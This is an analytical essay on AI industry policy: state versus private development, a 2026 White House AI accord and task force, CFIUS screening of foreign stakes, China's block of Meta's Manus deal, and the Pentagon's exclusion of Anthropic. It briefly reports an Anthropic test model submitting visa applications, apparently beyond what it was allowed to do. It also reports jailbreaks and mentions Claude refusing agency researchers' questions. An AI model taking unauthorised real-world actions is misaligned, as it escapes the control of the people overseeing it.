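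Cowen also wants to keep the state at a distance because he doesn't fully trust it, and this reason would hold even if officials were excellent at building AI. At the end of his column, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He gives the Vietnam War as an example of the United States going wrong. He wants fast private development and careful military procurement, along with some of the anti-war suspicion of the 1960s New Left and the libertarians.

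Even careful procurement gives the military the strongest models. Private ownership restrains the government only if the company can refuse some uses and enforce its refusal. It also lets a chief executive decide what the armed forces may do. TBPN Digest makes a related complaint that describing AI policy as a fight between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, leaves out voters.

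### From no takeover to fewer rules

None of this shows that AI companies should be free of regulation. Thierer himself considers generally applicable regulations and broad-based taxes better answers than government ownership. AI companies have often made the stronger claim that regulation would make America lose its lead.

In a March 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked for federal policy to override state AI laws. In place of state rules, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. It argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome state laws. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI also called extending fair use to AI development a security imperative. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

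The argument for pre-emption has some merit. Fifty legislatures can define a dangerous model in fifty different ways, which would be harder for a small developer to handle than for Google. But a single strict federal law would solve this problem just as well as a voluntary scheme. Chinese developers also face rules. The Cairo Review lists cybersecurity reviews, data rules, and requirements to file and register models among Beijing's means of control. To prove that regulation helps China, OpenAI would have to show that American rules slow companies down more than Chinese rules do, and by enough to matter.

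The copyright argument is largely about who pays. OpenAI talks of spending hundreds of billions of dollars, so it could presumably afford some of the cost of licensing. The time it might take to negotiate with millions of rights holders is a better reason for an exception than the expense. But it would also be a reason for a quick compulsory licence, which would let developers use the works without asking as long as they paid.

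Companies have asked for government support as well as freedom from regulation. The AI Now Institute describes an "AI arms race 2.0", in which governments not only deregulate but also favour the dominant firms through direct investment, subsidies and export controls. It traces much of this to the Biden administration, and says that OpenAI threatened to relocate if Washington did not support it enough. Thierer's case doesn't support these requests, because if officials can't tell which firms deserve investment, they can't tell which deserve subsidies either. He includes AI companies among those proposing the arrangements he opposes.

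### Anthropic and a lead for democracies

Anthropic's version of the rivalry argument concerns which kind of government would control advanced AI. The AI Now Institute reports that after the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued for speeding up American leadership because authoritarian governments might use AI to achieve military dominance. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that democracies should keep their advantage over authoritarian rivals. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to advanced chips.

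Like the rivalry argument in general, this argument doesn't require the developers to be private. The case for Anthropic building frontier AI also depends on believing that a safety-minded company will do it better than a government ministry would. The argument also assumes that a democracy with powerful AI will stay democratic. Anthropic seems to recognise this, as it has refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

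The Cairo Review objects that Anthropic often merges the claim that advanced AI is dangerous enough to need strong safety governance with the claim that the United States and its leading labs should keep a decisive advantage over China. Once the claims are merged, describing the danger more convincingly also strengthens the case for restricting China and gives China more reason to regard American labs as part of a national-security project. Each government then has a motive to bring its developers under closer control. A company that wants to stay private may therefore be helping to persuade its own government that it is too important to be left alone.

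A defender of Anthropic could say that both claims are true and support each other, since a larger lead would give a careful developer more time for safety work. This is reasonable, and some measures do serve both purposes. Guarding model weights, for example, keeps them from terrorists as well as from Beijing. But the two goals conflict when a measure would make the world safer and also help the rival. The Cairo Review mentions sharing with China something like a defensive version of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. This would make Chinese hospitals and power stations harder to attack, but it would also make it harder for American intelligence agencies to get into Chinese networks. Anyone whose main concern was safety would at least consider it, but the article calls any such proposal "politically radioactive" in Washington.

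Lehane's position has shifted. In 2025, he cited the narrowness of the US lead in asking for fewer rules at home. By mid-2026, the same article reports, he was suggesting that the United States use its lead to build a global system for governing AI that might include China. The two positions are compatible, because a country could want both light domestic regulation and an international agreement on the worst dangers. But he used the lead to argue for both, so its size alone is little guide to policy.

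### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration turned the case for private developers into policy on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the executives as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The one-page document is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

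The companies promised four layers of control. Citing a White House statement, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of the administration's task force met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates.

| Layer | What the company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
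| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Pay for or otherwise arrange an independent assessment of the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These commitments have dates attached, unlike many voluntary pledges. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose who examines it, and two companies could pass quite different examinations. The signatories plan to agree on standards among themselves. They also accepted that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord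 Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Trump wrote that the task force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect all Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

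Clayton's reason was that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The risk may well be high, but that doesn't explain why the controls should be voluntary. If all six companies carry out the same audits, the audits take the same time whether or not a law requires them. A law would also bind a seventh company that hadn't signed. The Accord's signatories themselves called the controls critical to a safe future "regardless of whether this is required". Clayton's argument works only if Congress would write worse controls than the companies or be slower to correct them. Thierer would probably say it would, and he might be right, but that is an argument about legislators and doesn't depend on China having an AI industry.

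The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and what the announcement calls model control and accountability.

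*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). The Force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

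The Force seems to have no way to punish a company that ignored this warning. Its charter limits it to recommending improvements under existing legal authority, according to Cybernews' account of the Wall Street Journal's description of the document. The government could apply pressure through procurement or Ferguson's powers at the Federal Trade Commission, among other means. But that would make the Accord less voluntary in practice than on paper, and companies would have to guess the rules from how officials treated the last offender. A developer that wants to be left alone might find a short statute less intrusive.

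The Justice Department set up a companion task force in October and announced it on 5 November. It will coordinate prosecutions involving AI and act against misuse by foreign states and criminals. It will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The federal government is thus acting against foreign and criminal misuse while leaving developers' own conduct mostly to the developers.

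### Whether talk of a race serves incumbents

The AI Now Institute argues that the largest companies wanted this outcome. It says industry has used the race with China to resist regulation since the mid-2010s. Its examples are a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill, all of which opponents said would help China. The institute writes that the logic of an arms race makes any restraint on corporate power unpatriotic. Its general complaint is regulatory capture, in which companies bend public policy towards their own interests.

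The history is the most persuasive part of the charge. A privacy law and an antitrust law would affect frontier research in very different ways, and some of those effects might be good for it. If companies give the same answer to both, they probably didn't base it on how each law would affect the race. Huang provides a different kind of evidence. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts chip exports, and Huang rejects the comparison between chips and nuclear weapons that supporters of restrictions often make. He may be right, but his position matches his company's financial interest, as OpenAI's position on state laws did.

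Nvidia's losses are also evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that race policy helps whichever companies are already large. The AI Now Institute concedes that export controls have made the arms race a "double-edged sword", because they closed a huge market to American chip and data-centre companies and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. An industry that fully controlled the policy would presumably have avoided this.

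The trade association NetChoice makes the industry's case against government equity stakes. It says private capital moves quickly and drops what fails, while Washington moves at the pace of a committee. It argues that America can't "out-nationalize a totalitarian state" and should rely on its greatest advantage, economic freedom. The argument works better against public ownership than against AI Now's complaint that private companies are using the state. It also exaggerates the contrast with China, where private firms such as DeepSeek compete fiercely and, if Cowen is right, produce the country's best models for much the same reasons as American firms do.

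The AI Now Institute argues that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a nation competitive. Free-market writers such as Thierer also have reason to worry about policies that protect today's leading companies, because the discovery process he describes requires that new firms can enter and old ones can lose.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *china has all but caught up the us*, treats a ban on Chinese models in the American market as protectionism that would raise prices and stifle innovation. American start-ups that build on cheap Chinese models would pay more, and OpenAI and Anthropic would face less competition. There could be a security case for keeping Chinese models out of government networks, where a hidden flaw might do serious damage, but the case is much weaker for a small company running a downloaded model on its own computers. Supporters of a ban who defend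 private developers because competition makes them better also have to explain why that competition should exclude Chinese companies.

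## Keeping developers out of foreign hands

Few people who want the government to leave AI companies alone would let a Chinese state fund buy one. A rival could buy a developer outright, take a minority stake that comes with a board seat or technical briefings, or hire its founders. Governments feared foreign control of other technologies long before AI, and in one case that fear led to a monopoly.

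### The Navy and RCA

After the First World War the British company Marconi offered General Electric (GE) $3,048,000 for 24 of its Alexanderson alternators, transmitters that looked likely to dominate long-distance radio. When GE said it would prefer royalties, Marconi offered another $1 million towards development costs, according to the online history United States Early Radio History. Captain Stanford Hooper of the US Navy warned the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, who was already campaigning unsuccessfully for the government to own radio.

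In April 1919 Hooper and Rear Admiral William Bullard met GE's executives and asked them not to sell. According to a participant's account in the magazine Radio Broadcast, GE executive Owen Young came to believe that going ahead with the British plan would be unpatriotic. The Navy then pressed American Marconi, whose owners and managers were largely British, to sell its business to an American firm. GE bought it and formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). The officers had proposed a monopoly on long-distance radio in partnership with the Army and Navy, and several officers sat on RCA's board, according to the design museum Cooper Hewitt. RCA's charter limited foreigners to 20% of the votes.

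Daniels had wanted a state-owned radio service, but the same fear of British control produced a private monopoly. An order forbidding the sale of the alternators would also have kept them from Marconi, while leaving other American firms free to compete. Edward Nally of American Marconi had proposed that his company and GE form a monopoly together in 1915, before the Navy became alarmed, according to a timeline from The College of New Jersey. The Navy's appeal to patriotism gave GE a respectable reason to do what people in the industry already wanted for commercial reasons.

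### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investment, also grew out of fears about particular buyers. In an opinion piece for the policy institute CEPA, Elly Rostoum traces its creation to worries in the 1970s that oil exporters would use their new wealth to buy American companies. Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, largely because Japanese firms were buying defence suppliers. Congress strengthened the committee in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) tried to buy operations at six American ports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). In 2018, when Congress was mainly worried about China, it passed a law extending reviews to some minority investments.

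CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. The definition of control in federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 800.208 Control*) sets no minimum ownership stake. Control means the power to decide important matters for the company, even if no one uses it. These matters include selling the main assets, closing a research site, appointing senior managers and setting the rules for confidential technical information. The power can come from shares, board seats, contracts, a special share or an informal agreement to act together. Some protections for minority shareholders, such as the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution, don't count as control by themselves.

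A stake without control may still fall under CFIUS if the company is a "TID US business", one involved in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, the stake must also give the investor at least one of the following:

- access to material non-public technical information
- a board seat, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate a director
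- involvement in substantive decisions about the technology, data or infrastructure, beyond voting its shares

A frontier developer could qualify as a TID business because of export-controlled technology or the personal data it holds, but not simply because it builds AI. Investors from a few close allies may be exempt from some of the rules.

In the regulations' worked examples, the rights attached to a stake matter much more than its size. The 4% example comes from the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, and the others come from the definition of control.

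| Foreign stake | Rights that come with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of a TID business | A seat as an observer on the board | No control, but a covered investment |
| 7% | Power to end significant contracts | Control |
| 9% | Veto over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Control |
| 13% | One of seven board seats, with standard minority protections | No control, but a covered investment if the company is a TID business |
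| 20% | Some standard minority protections, with a binding promise to stay passive | No control |

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but they are compulsory for some deals involving technology that would need an export licence and for some investments by foreign governments. The rule on government investments applies when one foreign government holds at least 49% of an investor that is buying at least 25% of the votes in a TID business, according to PocketLaw's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*. CFIUS can review a deal indefinitely if the company could have filed but didn't, while a deal it has cleared is usually protected from further review.

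The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, which includes a threat analysis by the director of national intelligence. If the risk remains unresolved, or a foreign government controls the buyer, CFIUS can investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide. The stages take 120 days at most, but companies often withdraw and refile a notice to gain time for negotiation. The law firm Dechert says in its *2026 FDI and National Security Review* that a notice usually adds three and a half to five months to a deal.

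CFIUS can approve a deal on conditions, which it calls mitigation. It may require a security officer to approve visits by foreign nationals, or require a proxy agreement, under which an approved person exercises the foreign owner's governance rights. Of the 207 notices filed in 2025, CFIUS cleared 15 on conditions, the parties abandoned ten, and presidents prohibited two, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026). CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements that year but made only 40 site visits, about half as many as in 2024.

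A presidential block can come years after a purchase. In 2020 the Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, which makes display equipment used in American military systems, without notifying CFIUS. Four years later CFIUS asked for a filing. Trump ordered Suirui to sell in July 2025, and the Justice Department sued in February 2026 because it still hadn't. In May a court ordered the transfer of Jupiter to a receiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). Nobody could buy OpenAI that quietly, but a buyer who held a small AI supplier for six years could learn its trade secrets before having to sell.

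### A sovereign fund with 2%

Suppose a Gulf state's sovereign fund buys 2% of a frontier developer in non-voting shares, with no board or observer seat, no technical briefings and no vetoes. The fund doesn't control the developer, and it has none of the rights that would make the purchase a covered investment. CFIUS therefore can't review the purchase, even though a foreign government owns the entire fund.

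If the developer is a TID business, a board observer's seat would make the fund's purchase a covered investment, and so would a private briefing on unpublished training methods. A veto over who runs the company would probably give the fund control, whether it held 2% or 9%. The fund could instead invest through an American venture firm. In some circumstances, the eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* lets a foreign investor sit on such a firm's advisory committee without triggering a review. But if that investor receives the developer's secret technical information, its indirect stake counts as a covered investment, and in the regulations' example it has to file.

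The rules measure an investor's rights fairly well, but they can't measure how much the developer needs the fund's next investment. If a developer hopes to raise $30 billion next year and the fund has hinted that it might provide $5 billion, the chief executive has a reason to listen to the fund's views on, say, where to build a data centre. The fund can have this influence without any votes, because it can refuse to invest.

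### Rain and the Gulf funds

The United States has forced at least one Gulf investor out of an AI company. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, had led a $25 million funding round for Rain, a Californian start-up that was designing AI chips and whose backers included Sam Altman. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had made the fund sell its shares after a CFIUS review. The main concern seems to have been the fund's ties to China.

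The following year Prosperity7 invested in Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large language models, according to the Financial Times. A supporter of the Rain decision could say this confirmed the fears about the fund, but the investment also illustrates a drawback of screening, since money that an American company has to refuse can go to a Chinese one.

Gulf funds have since invested in the frontier developers themselves. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. Two months later xAI named MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority among its investors. Such announcements generally name the funds but don't give the size of each stake or the rights attached, though an outsider would most need to know the rights, as the 2% example shows.

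Much larger sums may follow. According to CEPA, the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion across the American economy and Qatar $1.2 trillion, though some of this money may never arrive. Rostoum worries that the private companies shaping military AI depend on global investors, some of whom invest through funds that needn't disclose their backers. She also gives the best defence of the investments, which is that export law may forbid a company from sharing controlled technology with its own foreign shareholders, so they could invest without gaining access to it.

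Anthropic was slower to accept Gulf money. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national-security grounds. An Abu Dhabi state investor nevertheless bought about $500 million of the shares, roughly 3% of the company. In a July 2025 staff memo that Wired obtained, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated the region had $100 billion or more to invest and said staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He acknowledged that accepting the money would probably enrich dictators. The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September.

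Amodei tried to separate investment from control. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because authoritarian governments could use the computing power for military advantage or as leverage over democracies. He considered a purely financial stake much less dangerous, but conceded that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf governments some soft power over Anthropic.

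The distinction makes sense, but it fits poorly with Amodei's case for a coalition of democracies, since he was now proposing to make some authoritarian states richer to keep the democracies ahead. His proposal could be right if Anthropic's place at the frontier matters enough and the shares carry no influence. The claim that Anthropic needs Gulf money has been weaker since November 2026, when its share offering raised more than $100 billion, about as much as Amodei thought the whole Gulf might provide. But a listing also lets any sovereign fund buy shares through a broker, and CFIUS generally doesn't treat a purely passive holding of up to 10% of the votes as buying control.

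### Anthropic's ownership test for customers

Anthropic already refused to sell in China, but Chinese groups could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred companies from using its models if they were controlled by owners in countries where it doesn't offer its products, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based there. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to support the Chinese military or to train competing models through distillation.

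Anthropic was turning away Chinese-owned customers while seeking Gulf shareholders. It can defend both choices because a customer may get more of the technology than an investor does. A customer can distil a model by training another one on its outputs, while a shareholder with no information rights receives financial reports and perhaps a dividend.

Indirect ownership makes even a simple 50% rule harder to apply than it sounds. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The Chinese company's economic share of that firm is

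0.6 × 0.6 = 36%,

which is below the line, yet it can probably control the firm because it holds a majority at each step. Anthropic's rule therefore has to look at control as well as at multiplied percentages. A seller also has to discover who the owners are, and it can't compel anyone to answer as CFIUS can.

### China cancels Meta's purchase of Manus

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus at a valuation of more than $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as coding an app or preparing a budget. The company's Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its services in China.

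On 27 April 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and told all parties to withdraw. The one-line order gave no reasons (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, Associated Press). Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law. The purchase seems to have already gone through, since Manus's website described the company as part of Meta.

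The legal basis was a set of measures for reviewing foreign investment that took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that foreign investors must file before they take control of a business in certain sensitive sectors, including key technologies and important internet products. Control includes any ability to materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, even without a majority of the shares. A review can have three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 business days, and the authorities can order the parties to reverse a prohibited deal.

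Manus's Singaporean parent company posed a difficulty. Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, argues that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business rather than where its holding company is registered. If engineers developed the technology in China and the company remains closely tied to Chinese staff or data, moving the headquarters may not free it from their control. He thinks the authorities wanted to keep agent technology, data and talent from strengthening a large American company, and that they saw the relocation as an attempt to evade their rules. The authorities did not explain their order, so this is his interpretation, but it fits the facts. If he is right, Chinese founders who move their companies abroad may still need Beijing's permission to sell them.

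An order to reverse a deal can return shares and perhaps source code, but it can't undo what Meta's engineers have learned from their new colleagues. Press reports said that China had also barred Manus executives from leaving while officials examined the purchase. A travel ban is a much more direct way to keep knowledge in the country. The United States can require a licence before a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national, but it normally can't stop an engineer from emigrating to take a job with a rival.

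### Four defences against a foreign owner

Screening by a body such as CFIUS is the most flexible defence, because officials can accept a passive Canadian investor and reject a Chinese one with the same stake. This flexibility brings delay and uncertainty. Treasury is developing a "Known Investor" programme for frequent investors from allied countries, which might reduce both, although Kirkland & Ellis point out that it might just move the questions to an earlier stage.

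An ownership cap would be simpler than screening. American law still limits foreign ownership of broadcasters, much as RCA's charter limited foreign votes, and Congress could write a similar limit for frontier developers. Companies would know in advance which investments were allowed and could close deals faster. But a 20% cap would admit the investor in the regulations' example who holds 7% and can cancel important contracts, while excluding one with 21% and no votes. A cap for AI companies would need to count special rights as well as shares, which would make it much like screening.

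A golden share gives its holder special powers, usually vetoes, however small the stake. The American government received one in U.S. Steel in 2025, as part of the settlement in which Trump reversed Joe Biden's block on the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan. It lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. With a golden share in a frontier developer, the government could stop a sale without showing that the buyer was dangerous, and it would keep that veto after a CFIUS review had ended.

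The US government could also use its golden share for other purposes. If it could veto the developer's choice of managers or research sites, it would control the company under the definition CFIUS applies to foreigners. An owner worried about interference from Abu Dhabi might not feel much safer if the US government held a permanent veto. A golden share limited to sales and transfers of technology would avoid most of this problem, though officials would be tempted to widen it.

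OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal structures already give them some protection against foreign control, since outside shareholders can't appoint OpenAI's directors or outvote Anthropic's founders. But these limits apply equally to a Chinese state fund and a Californian pension fund. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could also approve a foreign buyer if they believed the sale would serve the mission, and CFIUS would then have to decide whether it was in the United States' interest.

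The existing defences against a straightforward takeover look adequate, so the fear that China will buy a leading American developer is a poor reason to nationalise one. The fear of influence through minority stakes is better founded, and the easiest remedy would be to make developers publish which foreign governments own their shares and what rights they have.

### What screening misses and what it costs

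The main objection to screening is that a rival has other ways in. Suppose it has a chance a of obtaining the crucial technology by buying into a company, t by theft and h by hiring, and that the three are independent. Its chance of succeeding by at least one route is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − t)(1 − h).

If a rival has a 30% chance of stealing a developer's technology and an independent 20% chance of hiring away its staff, it succeeds 44% of the time even when screening makes buying the developer impossible. A 5% chance of purchase would raise the total only to about 47%, so tightening an already strict system achieves little. Without any screening, the chance of purchase might be 50%, which would bring the total to 72%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest keeping a competent screen and spending additional effort on guarding the technology and retaining staff.

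CFIUS can't review a foreign company's hiring when no shares change hands. OpenAI, for example, hired the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, according to Chan and colleagues. A foreign company could hire an American start-up's developers in the same way. It could also open a laboratory in California and recruit there, since starting a new business doesn't count as buying one. American policy now calls for officials to consider extending reviews to new businesses set up by foreign investors, according to Dechert. Even then, foreign employers could still recruit people to work abroad.

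Some minority stakes also escape notice. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of deals that nobody had filed, opened formal inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. Most of the rest were probably harmless or outside its authority, so the small number of inquiries doesn't prove that it missed much. But the committee has to choose a few dozen cases from thousands, often after the investor has already had access to the technology.

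It is harder to estimate how much useful investment is lost to screening. The forced departure of a lead investor is serious for a start-up like Rain, but losing one fund will have little effect on a company that can raise $100 billion on the stock market. Strict screening therefore tends to favour the large developers over the small firms that might challenge them.

Critics also warn of retaliation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the Manus ban "mirrors U.S. export controls, entity lists, and investment curbs on China". Since January 2025 the United States has also restricted some American investment in Chinese AI. Each government now limits the other side's purchases as well as its own side's sales and funding, so American officials can hardly object to the principle. But Beijing had its own reasons to keep Manus, so the ban isn't clear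 evidence of retaliation.

The order may also work against Beijing. Zhou advises founders to think from the start about where they do their research, who owns the intellectual property and whether they will be able to sell. A Chinese engineer who follows this advice and hopes for an American buyer has a good reason to leave China before founding the company.

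## Government direction of private developers

CFIUS lets officials decide who may own part of a developer. A government can also influence what a developer does without changing who owns it. In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers predicted that the US government would do this more and more, a process they called soft nationalization but did not recommend.

The researchers reasoned that private American labs lead the field and that the United States treats military and technological superiority over China as a top priority. As AI becomes more important to security, officials will want more control over the labs. Taking them over would be expensive, face court challenges from the owners, and remove the competition and variety of approaches that produced the lead. But officials can get most of what they want through contracts, licences and rules. The researchers therefore expected the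 government to use these tools one after another as its fears grew, and to take ownership only as a last resort.

Put formally, the government is minimising a cost. Let K be the amount of control that officials think security requires. Each lever i adds control kᵢ at a cost cᵢ, which includes lawsuits and lost innovation as well as money. The government looks for the cheapest set of levers for which

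Σ kᵢ ≥ K,

and takes ownership only if no set reaches K or if the cheapest one costs more than owning the companies. A more frightening rival raises K, so the government pulls more levers. Ownership has also become much more expensive since 2024. Anthropic alone was worth almost $2 trillion when it listed in November 2026, according to a CNBC interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

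One early objection was that the term covers too much, since the government buys from and regulates most American industries and nobody says it has nationalised them. The researchers conceded that some of their levers, such as monitoring, didn't merit the term on their own. If every contract counts as evidence, the forecast can't be proved wrong. It is worth testing only if it includes the claims that control will grow step by step, that fear of a rival will drive the steps, and that the government will stop short of ownership.

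### The levers, from weakest to strongest

| Lever | What it compels | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Nothing, unless the company wants the contract; then it must accept the buyer's terms | Ordinary procurement law |
| Security clearances | Background checks, secrecy and protection against foreign control, in return for classified work | The president's power over classified information |
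| Testing before release | Early access for government testers, at present only by agreement | None while it is voluntary; a statute to make it compulsory |
| Export controls on models | A licence before a model goes abroad or to a foreign national | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though lawyers dispute whether it covers online access |
| Defense Production Act orders | The company must accept a government order and fill it before other customers' | Defense Production Act of 1950 |
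| Exclusion from supply chains | Contractors must keep the company's products out of government work | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA); a separate law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, for military systems |

Buying from a rich company gives the government little leverage over it. The contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Sixteen months later, Anthropic raised about 500 times as much from investors.

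Security clearances affect a company more, because they generally require American citizenship and frontier labs employ many foreign researchers. A lab that required clearances for its main research would have to exclude some of the researchers who helped make it a leading lab.

Government testing of frontier models before release rests on an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the order contemplates up to 30 days of government access before a model's release but disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If a developer refuses to hand over a model, officials who want to test it need a new statute or some other means of pressure.

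Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War and must periodically renew most of its powers. The act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others, and collect information from industry. Joe Biden used the information power in a 2023 executive order that made developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Using the priority power to make a developer supply a frontier model would be harder. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer could argue that a model retrained to drop its refusals is a new product. The government could answer that it was ordering the same model on different terms.

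Exclusion can damage a developer more than the other measures, even though it doesn't order the developer to do anything. Defence contractors may have to stop using the developer's models in their Pentagon work, so the developer could lose private customers as well as the government.

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

The Pentagon used the strongest measure first. It wanted access to Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026, after talks failed, Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under both exclusion laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials normally reserve the "supply chain risk" label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

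Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Lin also held that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by acting from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic.

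On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao concluded that it does not require hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required the same malice as the other law. The majority also found that the ban resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. The Pentagon had skipped the notice that FASCSA requires, but the majority considered this a harmless error.

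The evidence of risk was fairly thin. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, its model for government users, after delivering it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority was satisfied that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

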